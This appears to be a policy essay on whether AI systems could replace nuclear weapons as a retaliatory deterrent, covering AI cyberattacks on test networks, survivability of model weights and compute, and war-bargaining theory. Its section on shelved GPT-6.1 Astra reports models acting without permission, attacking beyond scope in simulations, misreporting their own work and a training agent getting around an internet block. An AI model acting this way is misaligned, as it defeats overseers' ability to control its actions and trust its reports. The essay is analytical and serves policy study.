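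That result also has major limitations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond. A setup mistake let the models begin deeper inside the network than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, who cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

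One AI model has completed a test attack on a defended network, so the lack of defenders in other tests should not count for too much. Booz Allen, an American consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, ran models against the network and used security logs and intrusion-detection sensors to check how far they got. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end. Booz Allen gave the models none of the supporting software that a real attacker would add, so weaker models might do better in practice.

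### From breaking in to ruin

A model could take over a company's network without doing ruinous harm to a country. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. The costliest cyberattack on record is probably NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017 but which spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, far less harm than Libya would suffer if it lost Tripoli and Benghazi.

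Governments already expect to suffer such attacks repeatedly and plan to recover from each one, so the harm falls short of unacceptable damage. The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 warns that British infrastructure is likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably by Russia, China or another hostile state, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks that year and classed 80 as nationally significant.

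Martin Libicki argued in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a RAND study, that threats of cyber retaliation are a poor imitation of nuclear ones. A cyberattack works only because the target's system has a flaw. The retaliating state often can't predict the damage, because it depends on how the target has set up its systems and how quickly its engineers repair them. An attack also shows the engineers where to look, so later attacks are likely to do less damage, whereas in nuclear war the thousandth bomb could be as destructive as the first. Libicki added that a victim may not know who attacked it, and that retaliation can't disarm an enemy whose weapons are skilled people and ordinary computers. He advised the United States not to prioritize investment in strategic cyberwar.

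Wirtz distinguishes retaliation that does all its harm at once from a campaign that hurts the target a little at a time until it gives way. He thinks conventional weapons suit such a campaign because the target can always expect worse to come. But if Libicki is right that cyberattacks lose force over time, the first blow of cyber retaliation would probably be the worst, and a government that got through the first month would have some reason to hold out.

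Another weakness is that cyberattacks can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a state has 50 surviving warheads, each with a one in ten chance of getting through. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. Now suppose the state has instead prepared attacks on 50 power companies, each with a one in ten chance of working, but all relying on the same software flaw. The attacks will all work or all fail, depending on whether the flaw has been fixed, so the chance that any of them works is still only one in ten. The average number of successes is five in both cases, but an attacker can be almost sure of losing a city to the warheads and has a nine in ten chance of escaping the cyberattacks unharmed.

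The example exaggerates the contrast, because warheads can also all fail for the same reason. Waltz's exception for a breakthrough in missile defence covers that case. A competent state would also look for many different flaws instead of relying on one. But to know how independent its attacks were, it would have to know which flaws its rival had already found and fixed, and the rival has good reason to keep that secret.

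For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had Americans read about hypothetical attacks on the United States. Some read about a cyberattack and others about an attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. People were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the harm to be comparable. This makes a cyberattack easier to use as retaliation, since it is less likely to start a larger war. It also makes the threat of one less frightening, because part of what deters an attacker is the fear that the conflict will escalate beyond anyone's control. An attacker who began with a cyberattack might expect no forceful response at all. However, the participants were members of the public responding to hypothetical attacks, and opinion could change quickly if a cyberattack killed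 thousands of people, which none has yet done.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders have started to get some of the best models before most attackers can. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, partners in Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs ahead of public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic put more than $100 million into securing critical software, and that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger.

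In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. On a smaller scale, AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of its own research platform for mistakes. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC also expect AI to help defenders spot attacks in progress.

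A state that had been relying on secret software flaws for retaliation would probably have lost some of them that June. It could find out which ones only by checking, and checking can reveal the access it wants to protect. Much of the world runs the same commercial software, so when an American company fixes its product for American customers, it also fixes it for any of America's rivals who install the update. The early-access programme therefore weakens any state's cyber deterrent by improving security in general.

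The repairs do not reach every system, because a disclosure helps users only if they install the update. Power, water and transport companies also run many old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and some of these are hard to patch. These old systems are the best reason to think that AI cyberattacks on infrastructure will keep getting through for years, but they do not show that a state could count on such attacks to ruin its enemy.

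### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. A state could threaten to answer an attack by sending large numbers of autonomous drones against the attacker's cities, bases or power stations. The attacker could jam the drones, shoot them down or send its own drones to fight them. Whichever side had the better software would have a large advantage until the other caught up.

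Iran's retaliation against Israel in April 2024 shows that defences can stop most of a retaliatory attack. After an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles, and Israel said that it and its partners intercepted 99 per cent of them. The drones were not very intelligent, and better AI might get more of them through by coordinating their routes or recognising decoys. The defenders also had plenty of warning and substantial foreign help.

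But the few weapons that get through do not do enough damage. If Iran had fired 300 nuclear missiles and 99 per cent had failed, the remaining three might still have destroyed cities, whereas three drones with ordinary explosives might wreck three buildings. The Hiroshima bomb had the explosive power of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Delivering that weight of explosive would take 300,000 drones carrying 50 kilograms each, and all of them would have to arrive. This comparison somewhat overstates the nuclear bomb's advantage, because many small explosions waste less energy than a single large one, and an accurate drone can hit a transformer or a refinery instead of a field. Even so, autonomous weapons would have to come close to defeating the target's defences before they could do ruinous harm. Conventional forces had long faced that requirement, and nuclear weapons removed it.

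Autonomous weapons are much better suited to deterrence by denial than to threatening ruinous retaliation, as a second-strike force does. A state that can quickly replace its losses with cheap drones may convince an invader that the invasion will fail.

### AI-aided biological weapons

Unlike the other candidates, biological weapons could, at worst, kill on the scale of nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them. Gregory Koblentz concluded in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that they are poorly suited to strategic deterrence because their effects are uncertain, defences against them are available, and an attack with them depends on secrecy and surprise.

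Uncertainty weakens the deterrent effect of biological retaliation, as it does with cyberattack. The spread of a disease depends on the weather, people's behaviour and the quality of the target's hospitals, so a leader who wants to attack can find an adviser who expects a manageable outbreak. The target can also defend itself with vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and quarantine, and has no equivalent defence against a nuclear explosion overhead. A government that knows which disease to expect can prepare for it, so choosing whether to reveal or conceal the weapon is at least as hard as in cyberattack.

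Disease also spreads slowly, and a contagious one could spread back to the country that released it or reach its allies first. A state that threatened to use one would be threatening its own population to some extent, and its rivals would notice this. A disease that did not spread from person to person would be easier to aim but also easier for the target to contain.

AI could in principle weaken the first of Koblentz's objections by making the effects of an attack more predictable. It would not remove the need for secrecy, and a state could hardly hold an open test to convince others. The target could also use AI to detect an outbreak earlier and develop treatments faster. It is uncertain which side would gain more, though a defender who only needs time has some advantages. A secret biological programme might still tempt a government that wanted to attack and hide its responsibility, so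 AI could make biological weapons more dangerous without making them any better at deterring attack.

### A threat to release an uncontrolled system

The most extreme possibility is a thought experiment in which a state announces that, if attacked, it will release a powerful AI system that nobody, including the state itself, can control. The state relies on the fear that such a system would be ruinous for everyone, and it does not need to aim the system or get it past any particular defence.

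Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, considered a nuclear version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His Doomsday Machine resembled the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, and its computers would detect an attack serious enough to trigger it. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine did well on most of these, but he rejected it as uncontrollable because nobody could stop it or limit the damage once it was triggered.

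An AI version would fail that test by design and would do badly on others too. Kahn could specify how his machine would kill people, but a state that released an uncontrolled AI would not know what it would do. The AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also achieve very little, because it would need compute, and the target could shut down data centres and use its own AI systems to hunt for copies. The state could not test the threat without carrying out part of it, so an attacker could again choose the estimate that suited him.

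The more convincing the state made its threat, the more enemies it would have. If everyone believed the threat, allies and neutral countries would face ruin over a quarrel that was not theirs, and they would have a strong reason to help destroy the system before anyone released it. A doomsday AI would threaten everyone all the time, since it might also escape by accident, whereas a submarine force threatens only the states that might attack its owner.

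A less reckless state might hint that its controls could fail in a war, without promising to release anything. This is a version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and a rival might well take it seriously. But it would still work only on rivals who already believe that losing control would be ruinous, and they are probably the most cautious ones.

### What far more capable AI could change

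AI had all these weaknesses in 2026, but defenders also had a chance of stopping nuclear retaliation when it was new. In the late 1940s, only aircraft could deliver atomic bombs, and they had to get past fighters and guns. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles largely solved that problem within about fifteen years of Hiroshima. AI could go through a similar change, most likely in cyberattack.

The argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would find new flaws as fast as defenders fixed the old ones, rather than depend on a stock of secret ones. It would find them in many unrelated kinds of system, so its attacks would no longer all fail for the same reason. A successful run against Zero Energy cost only $168, so a state could afford thousands of attempts at once. Even if no single attack was ruinous, the combined harm could be if the attacks repeatedly hit electricity, water, payments and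 telephones together. Engineers repaired the Ukrainian grid in hours because the rest of the country was working. Without fuel, telephones or a way to buy food, they might need months, and a great many people would die in a city that lacked clean water for that long.

Rapid progress gives this argument some weight. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models beat both trends. The best result in April was success in three attempts in ten on a weakly defended network. By December it was success in every completed run on a hardened one. AISI calls the December findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as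 The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

Defenders can use better AI too. AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier in cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A country without a leading AI company can therefore check its systems for weaknesses using models roughly as capable as those the best attackers had half a year earlier. This works well for software that its owners can update overnight, but it helps much less when a water company needs years to replace its control systems. An attacker needs only enough targets of that kind to do ruinous harm. AI might eventually rewrite the old software as well, but somebody would still have to shut down the plant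 to install the new version.

The opposing case seems strong in arguing that AI retaliation could become a dependable way to do serious harm, but weaker in arguing that it could dependably cause ruin. Serious harm requires only a lasting supply of badly protected targets. To be ruinous, the harm must also last while the victim's engineers, soldiers and AI systems work to end it, and nobody has tested whether it would. A state can prepare by keeping manual controls, spare transformers and stocks of fuel, none of which requires its AI models to beat its opponent's.

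Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges and to start models outside the network as well as inside it. A convincing test would also give a prepared security team the same model as the attacker. The team would fix every flaw the first attack had used, and the attack would then be run again on that network and on others the model had not seen. The test would include industrial systems and measure how long engineers took to restore service. If the attacks kept succeeding and repairs took weeks, an optimistic adviser would have little basis for arguing that defenders could limit the harm. If the success rate fell sharply once defenders joined in, or after the first round of repairs, the scale of the harm would still be open to dispute.

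Governments' plans can also be evidence of whether retaliation would get through. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that all but gave up defending their cities against missiles, because neither expected such a defence to work. By contrast, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, watch their networks continuously and practise recovering from attacks, which suggests that it still expected defenders to be able to limit the damage.

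## Whether an AI retaliatory force would survive a first strike and obey orders

Even an AI attack that no defence could limit would not deter an enemy who could first destroy the means of launching it. A missile submarine avoids this problem because it is hidden, keeps moving and carries almost everything it needs, including a reactor for power. Britain has kept at least one at sea since 1969, and its crew can retaliate without a working power station or telephone network at home.

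The parts of an AI force would normally be in different places, and retaliation would need all of them.

| What retaliation needs | Counterpart in a submarine force | Prospects in a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Warheads and guidance | Good, because copies are easy to hide |
| Compute | Missiles and launch tubes | Poor for large data centres, which are few, fixed and visible |
| Electricity | The submarine's reactor | Poor for large sites, which depend on substations and power lines |
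| Network access to targets | The missile's flight | Uncertain, because the target can close its connections |
| People or systems that give the order | National leaders and the crew | Uncertain in both cases |

### Hidden weights and visible data centres

The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, gives some idea. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state could keep copies of a model that size in embassies, bunkers and ships, but each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal it. If each copy had a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one of 20 being stolen would be about 18 per cent.

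Data centres are much harder to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, came next at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene could draw about 824. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

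Epoch AI finds AI data centres through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and sometimes estimates how much power they use from the cooling equipment visible outside. If a research organisation can do this with public and commercial data, a foreign military can too. The buildings at each site are also close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. An attacker might only need to destroy the substations that supply them.

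The owner of a destroyed data center could not rebuild it in time to retaliate. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but that is in peacetime, when chips arrive on schedule and construction sites are not under attack.

A nuclear-armed owner could threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who bombed its data centres. That threat might well protect the data centres, but the deterrent would be the nuclear weapons rather than the AI.

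### The survival arithmetic

Suppose a state has 20 hidden copies of a model's weights and three data centres that can run it, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy and each data centre, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* copies or data centres survives is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Force before the attack | Chance that something usable survives |
|---|---|
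| 20 copies of the weights, ignoring compute | 88% |
| Three data centres, ignoring weights | 27% |
| 20 copies and three data centres, with at least one of each needed | 24% |
| 1,000 copies and three data centres, with at least one of each needed | 27% |
| 30 small computing sites, each with its own copy of the weights | 96% |

Hiding more copies of the weights barely helps, because the force's chance of surviving is limited by its data centres. Adding computing sites helps a great deal. Storing a copy of the weights at each site makes the site a little more like a submarine, which holds several of the necessary parts in one place.

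A 24 per cent chance of retaliation can still be enough to deter. If the attacker stands to lose ten times what it could gain, any chance above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, makes its expected loss larger than its expected gain. But this assumes that the surviving force always does the threatened damage. If defenders would stop it two times in three, the chance of suffering the damage falls to about 8 per cent, and attacking looks worthwhile again.

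The independence assumption also favors the defender. An intruder who corrupted the original model before the state copied it would corrupt every copy. The small sites might also run the same cloud software and share its flaws. Adding sites would then add little protection, just as adding cyberattacks helps little when they all rely on the same flaw.

### How much compute would retaliation need?

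An AI retaliatory force may not depend on the three large data centres in this example, because companies build such sites partly to train new models, and running a finished model takes much less computing power. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips for just under two months, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory to hold the finished model. Frontier models in 2026 may be many times larger, but a model ten times the size would need only about ten such servers.

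One server might not do much damage, so the number of attacks a state wants to run at once matters more. The test attacks on the Zero Energy network allow an estimate of the hardware needed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost about $11 an hour, enough to rent four or five of Nvidia's H100 chips at 2025 prices of roughly $2 to $3 an hour each. A thousand simultaneous attacks would then need about 5,000 chips and six or seven megawatts, which a state could supply with diesel generators. The estimate is rough because OpenAI's price includes its profit and may not reflect its costs. But even if the attacks needed ten times as many chips, they would use less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch AI had recorded by May 2026, which was equivalent to about 760,000 H100s.

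Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it tracks held only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, leaving the equivalent of about 15 million H100s elsewhere. No state controls all of that, and much of it belongs to companies that might not want to take part in a war. Still, a government that set aside 150,000 chips, 1 per cent of the untracked total, could equip 30 sites with 5,000 each. On the table's assumptions, it could expect three sites to survive, enough for about 3,000 attacks at once. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also suggest that states could put data centres underground or spread the work across many locations.

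So the 24 per cent figure applies to a state that relies on its largest commercial data centres. A state that prepared for an attack could do much better. The risk that no retaliatory force would survive is therefore a weaker objection to AI deterrence than the satellite pictures suggest.

But surviving compute is worth less than a surviving warhead because it has to overcome the attacker's own compute. The victim's 15,000 remaining chips might face an attacker with hundreds of thousands still working, many of them running AI that searches for intruders and repairs flaws. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, argues that national power will depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. If so, a first strike could greatly weaken retaliation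 without preventing it.

Waiting would weaken an AI retaliatory force further. A submarine can stay hidden for weeks and still do the same damage, but a state that has lost its large data centres can no longer easily train better models, while its enemy can. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held during two years of rebuilding, the enemy's models would be able to complete tasks more than 30 times as long as they could at the start. The victim would therefore have a strong reason to retaliate quickly, before it had established who attacked it.

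### Foreign compute, smaller models and planted access

A state could keep some of its compute abroad. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI is to use, will have the equivalent of two million H100s by the start of 2028. To destroy it, an attacker would have to bomb a third country, which might bring that country into the war. But the host would have its own reasons to stay out, and could avoid becoming a target by switching off the site's power. A foreign site is therefore most useful if the host is already an ally and has agreed beforehand to let the state retaliate from there. Otherwise, threatening the host may work better for the attacker than bombing the site.

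Smaller models offer another way to reduce the need for large sites. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Sol as a cheaper model than GPT-6.2 Astra. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra, at about a fifth of the cost, on a test of whether project managers would accept a model's changes to real software. This suggests that a state could save a lot of compute by giving up some capability, although a lower price doesn't prove that Sol is a smaller model, and writing acceptable software is different from getting past an alert defender. The saving would matter less if the defender was running the best model available, because a small difference in skill might then decide whether the attack worked.

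The best way to keep an AI retaliatory force usable after a first strike is to have the AI break into the enemy's networks before the war. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. A state that had used AI to gain such access widely might need only a small program and a working connection to retaliate, in which case a first strike on its data centres would achieve little.

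Planted access has different weaknesses. The target may find it in peacetime, as the American agencies did, and the owner may not know how much access remains. The target can also disconnect from foreign networks once a war starts. The owner could plan for that by leaving programs that retaliate unless they regularly receive a signal to wait, but a broken cable or a clerical error could then set off retaliation without an attack.

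### Acting when ordered and never otherwise

Nuclear forces have the same difficulty, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. A commander who can fire without waiting for the president can retaliate after the capital has been destroyed, but can also start a war by mistake.

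Britain relies on people to deal with this. Each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, who keep it in a safe on board and open it only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, relied partly on machines. The American journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), and it worked roughly as follows.

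1. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If there had been explosions and the leadership was silent, a few duty officers in a deep bunker received the authority to launch.
5. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

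Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter with no officers in the bunker and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system, later argued that it let leaders wait when a warning was uncertain, because once they switched it on, retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and they died. This meets Waltz's requirement that a force should not have to fire early. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter an attacker.

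It would be hard for an AI version of Perimeter to detect an attack reliably. Perimeter looked for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, but a first strike on an AI force might consist largely of software failures and power cuts. The attacker might also be hard to identify because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, contrast this with nuclear attack, which satellites and the analysis of debris can usually trace to its source. An automatic system that retaliated after a cyberattack could ruin a country that was not responsible.

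A state need not give an AI that decision, though. It could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among several officers, much as coded locks prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. The model could not run until the officers combined their parts of the key. This could largely solve the "never" half of the dilemma before anyone gives an order. After that, the officers would depend on the model to attack only the targets they had given it and to stop when told.

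### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had this problem with a commercial model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards for following human intent. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times failed to report accurately what it had or had not done.

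The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a difficult task is finished. A military would value this improvement because a retaliatory force would need unusual persistence against targets that would do everything they could to obstruct it. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain describes how hard it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In Feaver's terms, the new model was better at "always" (acting when ordered) but worse at "never" (not acting without authorization).

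GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, had a similar fault. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that when AISI tested the model in simulated networks, it carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its scope and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI largely measured how the models respond to dangerous requests, while AISI measured what they did without being asked, and military commanders would need good results on both.

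OpenAI also had trouble stopping another model quickly. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI was working in peacetime, with its own computers and communications intact. A government trying to honour a ceasefire might have to halt thousands of agents at hidden sites it could no longer reach.

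These faults may be temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after it shelved the earlier version. Proving that a later model had no such faults would be harder. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings. A system on permanent duty with a one in a thousand chance each day of attacking without orders would have about a 31 per cent chance of doing so within a year. To be 95 per cent confident that the daily chance was below even that level, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. To be as confident that it was below one in a million, they would need about three million.

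### Would a rival believe the threat?

A government's doubts about its own AI could make its threat to retaliate less believable. A government that feared its AI would attack allies or refuse to stop might decide not to use it, and a rival could count on that hesitation. OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to people making slides and software, so a rival might reasonably doubt that a government would use a similar system in a war. But a government that had just lost its capital would accept risks that a company with customers would not.

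The Astra models mostly erred by doing too much, which could make retaliation seem more likely. Doubts about the point of revenge might hold back the victim, but they would not hold back a persistent model with orders to retaliate. If Waltz was right that deterrence only requires the attacker to be unable to rule out retaliation, poor control need not make the threat any less credible.

But a rival also has to believe that it will be safe if it does not attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that nuclear weapons are inert and very unlikely to launch themselves, so a state can keep them for decades without using them. If an AI system might attack anyway, the rival gains less by holding back. Suppose a rival thinks that the system on permanent duty has a 31 per cent chance of attacking it within a year, but would have only a 24 per cent chance of surviving a disarming first strike and retaliating.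 If nothing else deters the rival, it is safer attacking, even if its only aim is to get rid of the system.

The same lack of control would make a war harder to end. A country under nuclear threat can concede and expect its enemy to hold back its remaining missiles. Generous and colleagues argue that an AI outside human control probably could not be deterred, because it would not share a state's incentives. Its victims could not bargain with it either. A rival that expected concessions to make no difference would have less reason to offer them.

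A state could limit these dangers by keeping people in charge of the release and giving the model a short, fixed list of targets. But the more tightly it restricted the model, the easier the retaliation would be to block, because defenders would have fewer kinds of attack to prepare for. The state also could not use OpenAI's remedy after the September incident. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, but a model that has to break into a rival's power grid needs a connection to it.

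## Whether an uncertain AI advantage invites gambles

If retaliation by AI might fail for so many reasons, a rival has little reason to treat it like a second-strike force. The rival would see the AI mainly as an advantage in fighting a war, and nobody can measure the size of that advantage beforehand. Waltz thought that states with conventional forces go to war in large part because they misjudge their odds.

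### How private estimates lead to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states could usually do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division that the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational leaders still fail to reach such a deal. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They also sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal that both prefer to war.

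Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If both think the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and the second expects 30. Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose each state thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give 60 to both.

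Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan might have persuaded Russia to take it more seriously by explaining how it planned to fight, but it would then have lost the advantage of surprise.

Optimism causes war only if it outweighs the expected damage from fighting. In the example, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory have to add up to more than 120 per cent. If war did more than 50 in damage to each side, even two states certain of victory would together expect less than 100 from fighting, so there would always be a deal that both preferred. Nuclear retaliation raises the damage far above that level. AI retaliation would do so only if leaders agreed that it would get through, and they could dispute how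 much damage it would do.

AI leaves governments plenty of room for optimism based on private information. Each government knows the results of its own secret tests but sees only what its rival publishes. A government that has found flaws in a rival's power grid can only hint at them, because it has to keep the details secret. A government that has found nothing can drop the same hints, so the rival learns little from them.

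A government that doesn't know how strong its rival is may also gamble deliberately. Powell (2006) describes a trade-off between risk and return, in which offering a rival more makes war less likely but leaves the state with less. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the rival has a secret AI project. If the project has succeeded, the rival would win a war 70 per cent of the time and will accept no less than 60. If it has failed, the rival would win 40 per cent of the time and will accept 30. Offering 60 avoids war and leaves the government with 40. Offering 30 leaves it with 70 if the project has failed, but leads to a war in which it can expect only 20 if the project has succeeded. A government that sees a 30 per cent chance that the project has succeeded expects an average of 55 from the low offer, so it rationally makes that offer and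 accepts a 30 per cent risk of war.

### Fear of falling behind

Fearon's other answer, the inability to commit, applies even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose two states would have an even chance in a war today, but one expects AI to raise its chance to 80 per cent next year. Each would get 40 from a war now. In return for peace, the rising state could promise to leave the other 45 next year and take 55 itself, which would be better for both. But once it has its AI, the rising state could get 70 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the promise. The other state can foresee this, and does better to make a preventive attack while its odds are still even.

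*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers this the more serious of the two problems as a state approaches superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine what the United States could do about the fear that AI might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. They doubt that AI will make such a lead possible. But an adversary that believed it would, and expected the United States to use the lead to destroy it, might risk even nuclear war to keep the United States from gaining that lead.

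A promise of restraint would be hard to believe. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty large enough to bind a government today might seem trivial to it once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders could also change, or become more aggressive as domination came within reach. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if their country gained from it.

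Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add a qualification that is important for AI. Most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off, which normally deters the investment and avoids war. War is more likely when the rival might miss the investment. The state may then hope to finish its new weapons before the rival can react, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was aimed at weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

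Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, but not whether the model inside has just become much better at planning attacks. A government could therefore go to war over a breakthrough that had not happened, or it might misjudge who controlled a real one. Patell and Guest cite a finding from research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, that Chinese military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

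Two things weaken the motive for a preventive attack. A state that expects to catch up within months has less reason to start a war than one that expects to stay behind permanently, and the gap between American and Chinese models has recently been about half a year. An attack would also have to delay the rival long enough to justify a war. Patell and Guest note that writers on the subject disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

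### Tan's "suicide region"

States that fear falling behind might race instead of attacking. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger of the technology would not restrain them, even if an uncontrolled AI could ruin every country, because a catastrophe that harms everyone equally gives nobody a reason to let a rival go first. If so, fear of shared ruin would not keep states from releasing an AI too early the way it keeps them from starting a nuclear war.

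Tan models two states, each deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other the follower. Tan compares this choice with a state's decision whether to attempt a disarming nuclear strike. The formulas for the two decisions share most of their symbols, but π means something different in each.

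| Symbol | Deploying AGI | Striking first with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| V | The value of a safe AGI | The value of a successful strike |
| I | The cost of deploying | The cost of striking |
| D | Each side's loss if the AGI escapes control | The attacker's loss from retaliation |
| π | The chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research | The chance that the strike destroys the victim's arsenal before it can retaliate |
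| S | The follower's share of V | Not used |

The argument about AGI has four steps.

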